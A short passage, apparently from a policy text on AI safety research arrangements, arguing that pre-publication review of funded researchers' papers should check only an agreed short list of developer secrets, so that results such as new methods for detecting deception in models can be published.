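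Much of what performers learn is meant to be shared. A funding agency pays for safety research so that others can use the results, so a review that blocked every paper with a useful method would defeat the purpose. The host and the developer can agree in advance on a short list of secrets, such as the architecture and the training recipe, and check papers only for those. A performer who discovers a new way to detect deception in a model should be free to publish it, even though competitors will read it.
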